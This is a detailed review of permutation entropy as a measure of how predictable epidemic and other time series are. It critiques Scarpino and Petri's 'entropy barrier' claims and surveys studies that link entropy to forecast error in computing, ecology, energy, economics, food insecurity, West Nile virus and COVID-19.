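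They inferred from the high scores of short windows that most single outbreaks are predictable. As a guide, they plotted the median score of 20,000 outbreaks simulated with an SIR model, and suggested that forecasts from disease models should beat purely statistical ones for diseases that score above that line.

This inference has two problems. The windows start in random weeks, so a 16-week window is as long as an outbreak but may not contain one. Chlamydia, for instance, circulates all year. Short windows also score high whatever they contain. A three-week window has only one pattern of length 3, so its score at d = 3 is always 1.

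### Why the score falls even if nothing changes

Scarpino and Petri regard it as unusual that predictability falls as a series gets longer. They write that for every model with a fixed structure studied so far, including white noise, sine waves and chaotic systems, predictability stays constant or improves with length. The research they cite is about forecasts, which tend to improve when a method can learn from more of a chaotic series, but the predictability score behaves differently.

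Cuesta-Frau and colleagues computed PE for longer and longer stretches of many kinds of series, including random numbers and the logistic map, which were both generated by fixed rules. PE rose with length and then levelled off in all of them except those with strong drift or other marked changes over time.

The rise in PE follows from the formula for entropy. Suppose an analyst divides the patterns in a window into an earlier and a later half, with frequencies P and Q. The frequencies in the whole window are the average of P and Q, so

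H(whole) = (H(P) + H(Q))/2 + Jensen-Shannon divergence between P and Q

The divergence is never negative, so the entropy of the whole window is at least as high as the average entropy of its halves.

The ten weeks of the invented outbreak contain eight patterns. The first four, three of growth and one peak, have an entropy of 0.81 bits. The last four are all decline, so their entropy is 0. The two halves average 0.41 bits. They share no patterns, so the divergence between them is 1 bit, and the entropy of the whole window is the sum, 1.41 bits. The halves have an average score of 0.84, while the whole window scores 0.46.

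If d and τ stay the same, doubling the number of patterns in the window cannot raise the average score over all possible starting points for any series, apart from small effects at the ends. Scarpino and Petri searched for the best d, but they report similar findings with d and τ fixed.

The direction of their result was therefore almost certain in advance, and only the size of the fall can be informative. Much of that fall could come from ordinary seasons. The smooth 52-week wave in the earlier example has an average score, over every starting week, of 0.87 in ten-week windows, 0.79 in 16 weeks, 0.68 in 26 weeks and 0.52 in both 52 and 104 weeks. The curves that Xu and colleagues describe similarly start high, fall quickly and then level off, but anyone who has seen one full cycle of the wave can forecast it perfectly.

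A score that kept falling after the windows had covered many seasons would be better evidence of a changing disease. If the disease doesn't change, successive windows of several years have nearly the same pattern frequencies, so the divergence between them is close to 0. The analysis of whole series covers enough years to look for a continued fall, but each point is a different state's series. States with long records may differ from those with short ones in population, reporting and the years covered, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

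### Rescaling time by R0

Scarpino and Petri investigated why the scores of some diseases fall faster than others. They divided the length of each series by the disease's basic reproductive number, R0, using the average of published values. They then plotted PE against this rescaled length on logarithmic axes and report a best-fitting slope of 1. They conclude that a disease's R0 largely determines how quickly its score falls.

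A disease with a high R0 takes longer to reach a given entropy. If R0 were 15 for measles and 1.5 for flu, 20 years of measles would be equivalent to two years of flu. Scarpino explains this informally in *Forecasting infectious diseases can help public health officials fight epidemics*, a Northeastern University news article about the study. A person with flu usually infects only one or two others, but the virus can suddenly spread quickly if it gets into a school. Measles spreads "like wildfire" in a largely unvaccinated population, which makes it easier to forecast further ahead.

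The evidence for the rescaling is weaker than the neat slope suggests, for several reasons:

- On a logarithmic scale, dividing by R0 only shifts a disease's points sideways, because log(length/R0) = log(length) − log(R0). It can bring the diseases closer together, but cannot change the slope of any of them.
- Taken literally, a slope of 1 means that PE doubles whenever the length doubles. PE cannot exceed 1, so this can hold over only a limited range.
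- R0 is a number of people and does not include time. Two diseases with an R0 of 2 spread at very different speeds if one takes three days to pass from person to person and the other takes three weeks.
- There are only nine diseases, and they differ in much besides R0. Some are childhood infections that leave lasting immunity, while others are sexually transmitted and can infect the same person repeatedly.

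They also report that d explains much of what remains after the rescaling, and interpret d as a disease's basic unit of time for prediction. But they chose d by searching for the lowest entropy, which itself partly creates a link between d and entropy. Brandmaier (2015), in *pdc*, proposed the same search for sorting time series into groups. It chooses the pattern length at which the pattern frequencies are least even.

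*On the scaling patterns of infectious disease incidence in cities* (2018) summarises the nine-disease study as showing that diseases with a lower R0 are harder to predict on average, and reports lower scores for syphilis than for more infectious sexually transmitted diseases. It uses annual counts from cities with at least ten years of data. Ten annual counts give only eight patterns of length 3, so chance strongly affects each score. Syphilis is also comparatively rare, and small counts can lower a score regardless of R0.

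### Measles before and after the vaccine

The US licensed its first measles vaccine in 1963. Scarpino and Petri followed the Texas series to 1983 and found that PE rose significantly soon after the vaccine's introduction. They also compared pairs of 52-week windows in all states, and the average Jensen-Shannon divergence was higher when one window preceded vaccination and the other followed it than when both came from the same era. They write that predictability consistently fell after vaccination in diseases with data from both eras, although their main figures on this point show only measles.

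Permutation entropy does not depend on the size of the values, so the researchers conclude that the fall in cases is not a sufficient explanation and that the pattern of cases over time must have changed. They suggest that this reflects a change in the distribution of secondary infections (how many people each case infects and how much that number varies).

A vaccine that prevents most cases leaves small counts, which chance reorders more easily, so PE can rise even if the rules of transmission stay the same. Abeliuk and colleagues found that randomly deleting records raised entropy, which supports this explanation because deleting records cannot change how a disease spreads. They kept the d and τ chosen for the full series, so the rise did not come from a new search for parameters. They used WPE, which gives less weight to small fluctuations, so the effect on ordinary PE may well be larger.

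Noise can also explain the divergence between the two eras. Suppose that in a typical year before vaccination, growth and decline each make up 40% of the patterns and the other four make up 5% each. If small counts make all six equally common in a year after vaccination, the divergence between the two years is 0.17 bits, even though the rules of transmission have not changed.

There are nevertheless good reasons to think that vaccination changed the dynamics of measles. Models of transmission predict that after vaccination, cases vary more from year to year and the average age of infection rises. Ferrari, Grenfell and Strebel (2013), in *Think globally, act locally*, compared countries and found that these predictions generally hold. Graham, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Measles and the canonical path to elimination*, found that the size and frequency of outbreaks change in predictable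 ways as countries get closer to eliminating measles. Vaccination and birth rates change how many people can still catch the disease, which moves a country through patterns of outbreaks that theory had already described.

Either explanation, or both, could therefore account for the rise in PE. One way to separate them would be to delete cases at random from the pre-vaccination counts until their average matches that of the later years, then compute PE again. If PE in the real later data were still higher, that would point to a change in dynamics. Scarpino and Petri do not report such a test.

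### Markov chains built from the patterns

A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Scarpino and Petri used Markov chains to check whether random movement among the patterns could explain their results. For each series, they counted how often each ordinal pattern followed another and turned the counts into probabilities. They then started the chain at a random pattern and generated a sequence as long as the original.

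The simulated sequences had systematically higher entropy than the real series. This suggests that the real series contain more structure than the chain can reproduce, either because the process changes over time or because it has a very long memory.

This result is surprising for a long series, because a chain with the same transition probabilities as the series also has the same pattern frequencies. If growth makes up 30% of the patterns in 25 years of data, the chain will also spend about 30% of its time in growth. The simulated series should therefore have nearly the same PE as the original. The paper does not explain why the gap is systematic.

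A gap between real and simulated data is easier to understand in short windows. Real epidemics have long runs of growth and decline, while the quiet months between them are erratic. The chain blends the two kinds of period, so a typical simulated window is more mixed than a typical real one. Any regular season would have this effect, because a season is a form of long memory. The comparison therefore cannot show that the process is changing, and Scarpino and Petri leave open both long memory and a changing process as explanations.

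### Simulated outbreaks

Scarpino and Petri also simulated outbreaks to find out whether differences in people's contacts could affect the score. In the preprint, they used an SIR model on networks of contacts, with a fixed probability of transmission per contact. The probability needed for a large epidemic, called the critical transmissibility, is

T_c = ⟨k⟩ / (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)

where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of contacts and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of its square. If everyone has four contacts, T_c is 4/(16 − 4) = 0.33. If half the people have one contact and the other half have seven, the average is still four, but T_c is only 4/(25 − 4) = 0.19. With a transmission probability of 0.25, an infection would die out in the uniform network but could cause an epidemic in the uneven one.

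Entropy was higher in the more uniform networks. But the transmission probability was fixed, so changing the contacts also moved the outbreaks closer to the epidemic threshold or further from it. A reviewer asked the researchers to examine the network and the transmission probability together.

The published version uses a network of 1,000 people whose contacts change over time. Each person becomes active every 100 steps on average and meets others in a group, where anyone can infect anyone else. An active person always meets four others in the regular network, while in the irregular network the number averages four, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The probability of infection ranges from half to four times the epidemic threshold. Each outbreak starts with five infected people, and when it ends a new one begins, until the series has 5,000 steps.

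The irregular networks had higher predictability scores than the regular ones. The difference was largest below the threshold, where outbreaks die out, and smaller above it, where they grow into large waves. Scarpino and Petri conclude that variation in contacts is one likely reason diseases differ in predictability. But small outbreaks in a population of 1,000 produce low counts, so noise in the counts may explain part of the difference between outbreaks below and above the threshold.

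In simulations on both kinds of network, the score fell as the series got longer, just as it did in the real data. The population, the average activity and the rules for meeting others stayed the same throughout each simulation, so the fall in the disease data cannot be evidence that the rules of transmission are changing.

### The entropy barrier

The paper's central idea is the "entropy barrier". Scarpino and Petri argue that as a series grows to cover many outbreaks, its patterns become more varied, until its past no longer supports accurate forecasts. They say this barrier often lies beyond the time scale of a single outbreak, but they do not give a PE value at which forecasting fails.

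The idea confuses the length of the data with the forecast horizon. The score for a 100-week window describes past observations and does not show how far ahead anyone can forecast. The smooth wave and the steadily growing outbreak are counterexamples in opposite directions.

Scarpino and Petri cite five other studies in support. One, by Mahmud and colleagues, found that forecasts of six diseases in Mexico were often very accurate in the short term but quickly got worse further ahead. Another, by De Cellès and colleagues, found a sharp limit to how far ahead forecasts of whooping cough in Massachusetts were accurate. These findings are good reasons to expect a limit on how far ahead diseases can be forecast, but they do not show that a longer record of past cases makes a disease harder to forecast.

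In the Northeastern University article, Scarpino makes the stronger claim that "as you see more data, you actually become increasingly less certain". His more modest practical advice is that forecasters should keep collecting data and retraining their models during each outbreak, as meteorologists update a hurricane forecast with the latest sea temperatures and wind speeds. This advice is sensible whether or not an entropy barrier exists.

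### What "changing model structure" means

Scarpino and Petri attribute the barrier largely to "changing model structure". They mean that different processes generate the cases at different times, because people change their behaviour and movements, the pathogen evolves or a vaccine arrives. A reviewer wrote that the phrase was unclear, and Scarpino and Petri replied that even simple simulated systems become more or less predictable when the pattern of contacts changes or a parameter drifts.

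A longer record is still useful if only a quantity such as the number of susceptible people changes, because a model that includes that quantity can be fitted to data from before and after the change. Vaccination, for example, leaves the equations of an SIR model the same but reduces the number of susceptible people. The measles research of Graham and colleagues is another example, since countries move between regimes as their susceptible population changes. If the equations themselves change, old data may be misleading.

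Forecasters often choose between models by cross-validation, fitting each model to part of the data and testing it on the rest. Scarpino and Petri warn that if different models are right in different periods, the model that does best over 50 years may not be the best one for next winter. This is a reasonable warning, but a permutation entropy that changes over time is not enough to show that it applies to a particular disease, because permutation entropy also changes with the season, the number of cases and the quality of reporting.

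### The reviewers' objections

One of the paper's three reviewers questioned its novelty, because other researchers had already used permutation entropy to measure predictability, and it was known that forecasts have a limited horizon and that predictability depends on how much people's contacts vary. Scarpino and Petri replied that earlier evidence came from simulations or depended on a particular model, while theirs came from comparing many diseases without a model. They also believed they were the first to use permutation entropy to detect a change of model structure in an ecological time series.

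Another reviewer objected that the paper used SIR simulations to explain some features of the data, although one figure showed that the diseases did not behave like an SIR outbreak. The reviewer called this picking and choosing. Scarpino and Petri answered that the simulations were a reference point and a simple setting in which to explore possible mechanisms. The same reviewer had criticised a plot of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure that gives different results depending on which of two windows comes first. Scarpino and Petri replaced it with the symmetrical Jensen-Shannon divergence.

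The reviewer who asked for a fuller study of networks found the revised version much better, but was still not completely convinced by the simulations because the networks were so specific. Scarpino and Petri agreed they had used one particular example, and said they only wanted to show that such changes in predictability were possible.

The reviewer who questioned the novelty also called the analysis post-hoc, because nobody knows the best d and τ in advance. Scarpino and Petri said this problem was a key motivation for the study. They thought the study's main practical lesson was that the best settings may differ between diseases and between outbreaks.

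### No forecasts

Scarpino and Petri did not forecast any of the nine diseases, so they could not compare their scores with forecast errors. They inferred their claims about accuracy from entropy, including that single outbreaks should be predictable, that disease models should do well when entropy is low, and that prediction error can increase with more data. For the link between entropy and accuracy, they rely on research in other fields, including work by Garland and colleagues and by Pennekamp and colleagues.

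A researcher could use the Texas measles series to test directly whether forecast errors are smaller after low-entropy windows than after high-entropy ones. This would mean forecasting each week from the counts before it, with both a disease model and a statistical method. The results would also show whether the statistical method does better than the disease model when entropy is high.

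## Does lower entropy go with smaller forecast errors in other fields?

Scarpino and Petri relied on studies of computers and wild populations. Those studies made forecasts and found smaller errors where entropy was lower. Later studies of food shortages, business statistics and electricity found either a weaker link or good forecasts despite high entropy. The results disagree partly because the studies measured error differently.

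### Eight signals from one computer

Garland and colleagues recorded how many instructions a processor completed per clock cycle while it ran three programs: a four-line loop that fills part of a matrix, a compiler, and a routine that computes the singular values of a matrix. The routine goes through phases that look very different, so the researchers divided its record by eye into six segments. This gave eight signals in total, and 15 runs of each produced 120 time series.

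They forecast every series with four methods. The first repeats the last value, and the second uses the average of all past values. The third is ARIMA, with settings chosen automatically by software. The fourth, the Lorenz method of analogues, finds the stretch of the past that most resembles the present and forecasts whatever followed it. Only this last method can use nonlinear structure. They trained each method on the first 90% of a series and forecast the rest one step at a time, refitting after every new value.

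Their error measure was the mean absolute scaled error (MASE):

MASE = average absolute forecast error in the test period ÷ average absolute change between successive values in the training period

The denominator is the error that repeating the last value would have made on the training data, so a MASE below 1 means the forecast had a smaller error than that. The last-value forecast does not always have a MASE of 1, because the training and test periods differ. The table gives averages over the 15 runs, ordered by weighted permutation entropy (WPE).

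| Signal | WPE | Last value | Past average | ARIMA | Analogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix loop | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Routine, phase 5 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 20.87 | 2.37 | 0.72 |
| Routine, phase 3 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 31.39 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Routine, phase 6 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 2.20 | 1.44 | 0.74 |
| Routine, phase 4 | 0.83 | 1.03 | 2.66 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Routine, phase 2 | 0.85 | 1.13 | 3.05 | 2.16 | 1.28 |
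| Compiler | 0.94 | 1.14 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Routine, phase 1 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 2.68 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

The matrix loop's signal is chaotic but has a lot of structure. The analogue method forecast it twenty times better than repeating the last value did, while ARIMA, a linear method, was only 1.7 times better. The compiler's signal has almost no usable structure, and the more sophisticated methods forecast it worse than repeating the last value did.

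Phase 1 doesn't fit the pattern. It has the highest WPE, yet three of the four methods have a MASE below 1. Garland and colleagues trace this to MASE's denominator, the error of repeating the last value. The signal stays in a narrow, noisy band more than 80% of the time, with frequent dips that last a single measurement, and about 40% of last-value forecasts are off by the size of a dip. This makes the other methods look good by comparison. Repeating the last value was also a poor benchmark in the large region with steady case counts, where a constant forecast had 0.71 times the error. ARIMA's MASE on phase 1 was also 0.71, so ARIMA may have done little more than forecast the usual level.

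The rank correlation between WPE and error is 0.60, where 1 would mean that the two orderings agree completely. The error used for each signal is that of the method with the lowest average error. Without phase 1, the correlation is 0.96. If WPE and error were unrelated, eight signals would give a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.60 about one time in eight. The 15 runs add little evidence, because a signal's WPE hardly changes from run to run. Among the six phases of the single routine, the closest case here to following one series over time, the correlation is only 0.31.

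### A curve for spotting the wrong method

Garland and colleagues plotted WPE against the MASE of the best forecast for each of the 120 series and fitted the curve

WPE = 0.0797 × log₂(1520 × MASE + 1)

Their constants match the data when the logarithm is to base 2. The curve they chose starts at zero because they expected a series with no entropy to be perfectly predictable. It flattens out because WPE cannot exceed 1.

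A forecaster can use the curve to decide whether to try another method. For the matrix loop, which has a WPE of 0.51, the curve gives a MASE of about 0.06. ARIMA's MASE was 0.60, ten times larger, which suggests that the series has structure ARIMA isn't using and that another method is worth trying. The analogue method reached 0.05. For phase 6, the curve gives 0.44. ARIMA's 1.44 is far above that, but the analogue method's 0.74 is roughly within the band of uncertainty around the curve. There is less reason to try another method when the error is already near the curve.

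Such a check is useful because automatic software always returns a model, even a bad one. For example, ARIMA's errors on the matrix loop varied a lot between runs. In five of the 15 runs, the software's test for drift led it to leave out a drift term. When Garland and colleagues forced the software to include the term, the extra variation disappeared.

The curve has three weaknesses as a standard for judging other data. First, it shows how well the best of four methods did, so it can't reveal structure that all four missed. Second, its lower end rests on one program, since every other signal has a WPE of at least 0.68. Third, when a forecaster uses the curve to estimate error from WPE, each extra 0.08 of WPE doubles the estimated MASE, except at the smallest errors. If WPE varies by chance as much as PE did in Bandt's simulated random walks, chance alone could double or halve the estimate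 for a window of 100 values.

Garland and colleagues present the curve as an empirical rule and caution that it would look different with another error measure. In preliminary work, several other series fell inside its band, including two standard chaotic systems and a random walk. The random walk can be checked by calculation. At d = 3 its WPE is 0.88 and its best possible MASE is 1, where the curve gives a WPE of 0.84. Pure noise around a fixed level, like phase 1, lies well above the curve. Its WPE is 1 and its best possible MASE is 0.71, where the curve gives a WPE of 0.80.

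### Wild and laboratory populations

Pennekamp and colleagues tested the link on far more varied data, 461 records of population size from field surveys and laboratory cultures. The records were short, with a median of 50 observations and a range of 30 to 197. The median WPE at d = 3 was 0.84. They made forecasts with empirical dynamic modelling, a relative of the method of analogues, choosing its settings on the first two-thirds of each record and testing it on the last third. They measured error as the root mean squared error divided by the range of the observed values.

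Errors were larger where WPE was higher. In a regression with several predictors, WPE explained 21% of the variation in error (95% interval 15–27%), the length of the record 18%, the degree of nonlinearity in the dynamics 6%, and the number of past values the model needed 4%. All predictors together explained 35%. The separate shares add up to more than that because each measures what a predictor explains after allowing for the others. Whether the data came from the field or the laboratory made no detectable difference.

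Longer records had smaller errors at the same WPE. In the regression, 28 extra observations offset a WPE that was 0.1 higher. If more data made a disease less predictable, as claimed, one would expect the opposite, although that claim concerned the score rather than forecast errors. Part of the advantage comes from measuring errors relative to the range, because the range of a random sample grows with its size. The test covers 10 observations for the shortest record and 66 for the longest. For normally distributed noise, the best possible forecast has an error of about 0.32 times the range with 10 observations and about 0.21 times with 66, so the error would fall by about a third without any improvement in forecasting.

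Pennekamp and colleagues also ran the logistic map at 500 growth rates and added observation noise, which affects only the measurements, and process noise, which changes the population itself and so carries forward into later steps. WPE and forecast error still rose together under strong observation noise, especially where the dynamics were chaotic, but strong process noise largely hid the relationship. Epidemics have both kinds of noise, since reporting errors distort case counts and chance infections cause further infections.

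A population that alternates between two sizes is easy to forecast, but its WPE at τ = 2 was close to 1 when there was a little noise, because at this delay each pattern compares values that differ only by the noise.

Pennekamp and colleagues compared each record's forecast error with the error expected at its WPE to find forecasts worth re-examining. In one record, a single forecast early in the test period was far off and inflated the error. In another, the model missed a decline that continued through the test period. The researchers add that the most obvious failures would be noticeable without calculating entropy.

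### What each error measure divides by

Comparing forecast errors across series of different sizes requires dividing each error by some quantity, and the choice of divisor can reverse the result. Two earlier examples show how this happens, the large region whose case counts are flat apart from chance variation and the random walk in weekly admissions. The table assumes the best possible forecast one week ahead.

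| | Flat series | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| PE at d = 3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| WPE at d = 3 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Average miss | 80 | 8 |
| Miss as a percentage of the level | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| MASE | 0.71 | 1 |
| Root mean squared error ÷ range over 20 weeks | 0.27 | 0.17 |

The random walk has the lower entropy. It is harder to forecast than the other series when error is measured by MASE, easier when measured by the range-based error, and equally hard when measured in percentage terms. This pair would therefore support the link in a study that used the range, as Pennekamp and colleagues did, but would be evidence against it in a study that used MASE.

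The same effect appears in real data from the German power grid. Feistel, Domagk and colleagues (2026), in *Predictability Measures for Power Quality Time Series in Medium-Term Forecasting*, collected 2,807 weekly series of measurements such as voltage distortion at 66 sites. They trained eight models on 105 weeks of data and used them to forecast the next 36. They computed candidate predictability measures, including PE and WPE at d = 3, from the training weeks alone, as a forecaster could in practice. Garland and Pennekamp and their colleagues instead describe computing entropy from each whole series.

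The crest factor and SVD entropy stood out, while PE and WPE did not. The crest factor is the largest value divided by the root mean square. SVD entropy is low when a single shape accounts for nearly all the variation in short stretches of the series. The rank correlation with the percentage error was at least 0.68 for the crest factor and at least 0.76 for SVD entropy, but both measures correlated only weakly with MASE and the range-based error.

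A likely reason is that small fluctuations around a high level give a series a low crest factor, a low SVD entropy and a small percentage error. Ordinal patterns discard the size of the fluctuations relative to the level, and MASE and the range-based error remove its effect by dividing by the series' own movements.

Forecast errors also depend on the horizon. For a random walk, the typical error grows with the square root of the horizon, so the best possible MASE rises from 1 for the next day to 2.6 on average over the next 14 days. PE is the same for both. Shu and Lampos (2026), in *Model-agnostic predictability quantification of multivariable time series*, criticise PE for ignoring the horizon and other variables that could help the forecast. Their alternative finds similar past stretches and checks, separately for each horizon, whether similar futures followed them. On six simulated systems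 whose predictability they could work out, its average correlation with the true value was 0.96. They did not run PE on these systems, so the test doesn't show how much worse PE would have done.

### Business and economic series

The largest comparison used 22,610 series from the M4 competition, a forecasting contest with data from business, finance, industry and demography. In *Time Series Complexities and Their Relationship to Forecasting Performance*, Ponce-Flores, Frausto-Solís and colleagues (2020) examined forecasts from four methods: the contest's winner, which combines exponential smoothing with a neural network, and the older methods Theta, ARIMA and exponential smoothing. They report that errors tended to be high for series with high complexity.

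Their "complexity" is not entropy, though. For PE, the formula is

complexity = 4 × PE × (1 − PE)

Complexity is highest when PE is 0.5 and falls to 0 when PE is 0 or 1. A PE of 0.2 and a PE of 0.8 both give a complexity of 0.64, and pure noise has the same complexity as an unbroken rise. For series with a PE above 0.5, greater complexity means lower PE. In that range, the finding that greater complexity goes with larger errors would point away from the link that Garland and colleagues describe. Ponce-Flores and colleagues present their finding in plots that combine several measures, and they don't give a correlation between PE and error.

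They also found that most daily series were among those with the largest errors. The contest asked for forecasts of 14 daily values, and if those series behave much like random walks, even the best possible method would get a MASE well above 1.

The study gives better evidence on whether entropy helps to choose a method. ARIMA was the most accurate on 6,838 series, the contest winner on 6,384, exponential smoothing on 5,064 and Theta on 4,324. No region of the plots favoured any of the four. All four methods are statistical, so this does not directly test Scarpino and Petri's idea of using entropy to choose between statistical and disease models, but it does not support that idea either.

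### Low scores and good forecasts in food insecurity

Foini, Tizzoni and colleagues (2023), in *On the forecastability of food insecurity*, applied Scarpino and Petri's procedure to the share of people with insufficient food consumption, measured daily in 65 areas of Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Mali, Nigeria, Syria and Yemen. They averaged the predictability score over windows of 10 to 100 days. It never exceeded 0.5 and was often between 0.1 and 0.2. They concluded that forecasts from past values alone "would not be successful" and built a machine-learning model that also used conflict deaths, food prices, rainfall, vegetation and the dates of Ramadan.

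Their own results contradict that conclusion. Repeating the last value, which uses only past data, explained 99% of the variation one day ahead. At 30 days it still explained 65% in Yemen and 31% in Syria, compared with 72% and 47% for the machine-learning model. In the other four countries, which had much less data, the model did worse than repeating the last value at every horizon.

A low score and a good forecast can coexist here because of how the data are produced. Each daily figure pools interviews from several preceding days, so successive figures share most of their interviews. The change from one day to the next reflects only the interviews that enter and leave the window, and much of it is sampling noise, while the level moves slowly. As with the random walk, ordinal patterns reflect the erratic changes and miss the steady level. Some of the 99% also comes from lasting differences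 between areas. In Yemen the affected share ranged from 20% to 60%, and a rule that repeats each area's own level captures those differences.

Seven-day averages of epidemic data overlap in the same way. Foini and colleagues had scores and errors for dozens of areas but did not check whether areas with higher scores had smaller errors.

### Between series and within one

An association across many series doesn't show that forecasts of one series improve when its entropy falls. For instance, slow-moving populations may have both lower entropy and smaller errors than fast-moving ones, even if week-to-week changes in a population's entropy don't predict the next week's error. A forecaster who tracks PE over rolling windows needs to know whether entropy and error are linked within one series, but most of these studies measured the link only across series.

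The closest test comes from *Beyond Model Ranking*, in which Feng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) propose a new measure of how hard each stretch of a series is to forecast. Using electricity data, they correlated PE, WPE and their own measure each with the squared errors of DLinear, a simple linear forecasting model, for forecasts of 96 to 720 time steps.

| Measure | Correlation with forecast error |
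|---|---|
| PE | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| WPE | 0.17 to 0.25 |
| New measure | 0.86 to 0.91 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it explains, so PE accounted for at most 1.4% of the variation in error and WPE for about 6%. Both are much less than the 21% in the ecological records.

The comparison with the new measure makes PE look weaker than it is. Feng and colleagues calculate their measure from the history and the future values that the model is supposed to forecast, including the difference between their average levels, so it can help explain errors afterwards but cannot be used to predict them. It is also in the same units as the squared error, so large swings raise both, while PE ignores the size of swings by design. These problems do not change the low figures for PE and WPE. WPE, which takes some account of size, did better than PE at every horizon.

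### Does PE add anything to autocorrelation?

Autocorrelation is as easy to compute as PE, so PE is useful only if it adds information that autocorrelation doesn't give. At d = 3, it adds none for normally distributed series whose behaviour does not change over time, because the formula of Dávalos and colleagues calculates PE from only the correlations between values one and two steps apart.

It also loses much of what they contain. The table shows five such series and, for comparison, the random walk.

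| Series | Variance explained by the last value | Best possible MASE, one step ahead | Predictability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0% | 0.71 | 0 |
| Each value keeps half of the last deviation from the average | 25% | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| Each value keeps 90% of it | 81% | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Each value reverses 70% of it | 49% | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Very slowly changing level plus noise, with correlations of 0.9 | 81% | 0.71 | 0 |
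| Random walk | not defined | 1 | 0.03 |

The scores all lie between 0 and 0.03, while the share of variance explained by the last value ranges from 0% to 81%. The random walk and the series that reverses 70% of each deviation have the same score, although the best MASE is 1 for the random walk and 0.39 for the other series. The series with a slowly changing level scores 0, like white noise, even though the last value explains 81% of its variance.

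PE can detect nonlinear structure that autocorrelation misses. Successive values of the logistic map 4x(1 − x) are uncorrelated, so an analyst who looked only at autocorrelation would mistake the series for noise. Its PE at d = 3 is 0.83, compared with 1 for white noise. The matrix loop is a real example, where low WPE indicated structure that ARIMA mostly missed because it uses only linear correlations.

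We do not know how often this advantage matters in practice. Pennekamp and colleagues did not include autocorrelation among their predictors, so it could have explained some of the 21% of variation they attribute to entropy equally well. Garland and colleagues do not compare WPE with autocorrelation as a guide to the errors either. A direct test would compute PE and autocorrelation from the training part of each series, then check whether adding PE to a regression that already includes autocorrelation improves the prediction of forecast error.

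## Do outbreaks with lower entropy get better forecasts?

Three studies have compared PE with the scores of real outbreak forecasts, two for West Nile virus in US counties and one for weekly COVID-19 cases. No such comparison seems to exist for influenza or dengue. The closest evidence for influenza is a study of hospital admissions that uses a different predictability score. Where these studies find that more regular series get better forecasts, differences in case numbers could explain much of the link.

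### Scoring a forecast that gives a range

The 23 quantiles that US forecasting hubs collect for each forecast consist of a median and the two ends of 11 intervals. A 50% interval, for example, should contain the outcome half the time. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to score such forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS). Take an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α. Its score is

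interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

The WIS combines these scores with the error of the median:

WIS = [½ × |outcome − median| + Σ (α/2) × interval score] / (K + ½)

where the sum runs over the K intervals. Lower is better. With no intervals, the formula reduces to the absolute error.

Suppose a forecast has a median of 100 admissions, a 50% interval of 80 to 120 and a 90% interval of 60 to 150. If 110 people are admitted, the median contributes 5, the 50% interval 10 and the 90% interval 4.5. These add up to 19.5, and dividing by 2.5 gives a weighted interval score (WIS) of 7.8. If 160 people are admitted, the outcome lies outside both intervals. The contributions rise to 30, 50 and 14.5, and the WIS is 37.8.

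Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside an interval. A forecaster's 95% intervals should cover about 95% of outcomes, and lower coverage means the forecaster was overconfident. Very wide intervals would achieve high coverage without being useful, but the WIS penalises width.

The WIS is in the units of the outcome, so large states have larger scores. Researchers therefore often take logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring. An error of 0.1 on the natural-log scale is roughly a 10% error.

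### West Nile virus

West Nile virus, which mosquitoes spread, causes disease of the brain or nerves in fewer than 1% of the people it infects. In 2020, CDC asked teams to forecast how many such cases each of 3,108 US counties would report that year. Fifteen teams gave probabilities for 15 ranges, from zero cases to more than 200. *Evaluation of an open forecasting challenge* (Holcomb, Mathis and colleagues, 2023) used the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the range that occurred. A perfect forecast scores 0, and one that spreads its probability evenly over the 15 ranges scores −2.71. The ensemble, an average of the submitted forecasts and a simple statistical model, scored −0.25, which corresponds to a typical probability of 78% for the correct range.

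Holcomb and colleagues then looked for county features associated with better ensemble scores. One was a low PE of the county's past annual counts. Skill fell as PE rose and levelled off above a PE of about 0.7. This is direct evidence that lower entropy is associated with better forecasts of a disease, but we may learn little from it about patterns over time.

Most counties have no cases in most years. In 2020, 2,927 of the 3,108 reported none. If PE is computed from 20 annual counts with d = 3 and ties ranked by order of appearance, a county with no cases has a PE of 0. A single case in one year raises PE to 0.24, and single cases in two separate years raise it to 0.38. A county with many cases every year, in random order, has a PE of about 0.95. In this range PE mainly reflects how often a county has any cases. Counties that almost never have cases are easy to forecast, because a forecast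 of zero is usually right. Breaking ties at random would give the counties without cases, which are the easiest to forecast, a PE close to 1.

The success of a simple model supports this reading. It fitted a negative binomial distribution, which is standard for counts that vary more than Poisson counts, to each county's past annual totals. Shuffling the years would change PE but not the model's forecast. The model scored better than the ensemble at every submission date, and only one team's final forecast scored higher, by a margin that could be chance. The best forecasts therefore gained little or nothing from the order of the years, which is all that PE measures.

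CDC repeated the exercise in 2022 with quantile forecasts. *Evaluation of the 2022 West Nile virus forecasting challenge, USA* (Harp, Holcomb and colleagues, 2025) reports that forecast skill was strongly related to both PE and the number of years in which a county had reported cases. These two features overlap, as the calculation above shows. About a third of the counties, 1,054, had never reported a case of the severe disease, and only 13 of them reported their first in 2022. This time the ensemble came first, with a WIS of 0.058 on the log scale, just ahead of the simple model at 0.059.

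### COVID-19 cases week by week

Mills, Irons and colleagues (2025), in *From metric to action*, come closest to what an epidemic forecaster would want to know. They measured how useful COVID-19 forecasts were for decisions and linked that usefulness to the predictability of the epidemic. According to White and León's *Forecastability of infectious disease time series* (2026), they computed PE from weekly cases over a trailing 12-week window and compared it with forecast performance over time. The ensemble generally did better than other models, especially at longer horizons, and kept its advantage when predictability was low.

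That result helps a health department decide which forecast to rely on during an irregular period, but it does not show whether forecast errors grow with PE. The ensemble could keep its lead whether or not forecasts get worse as PE rises.

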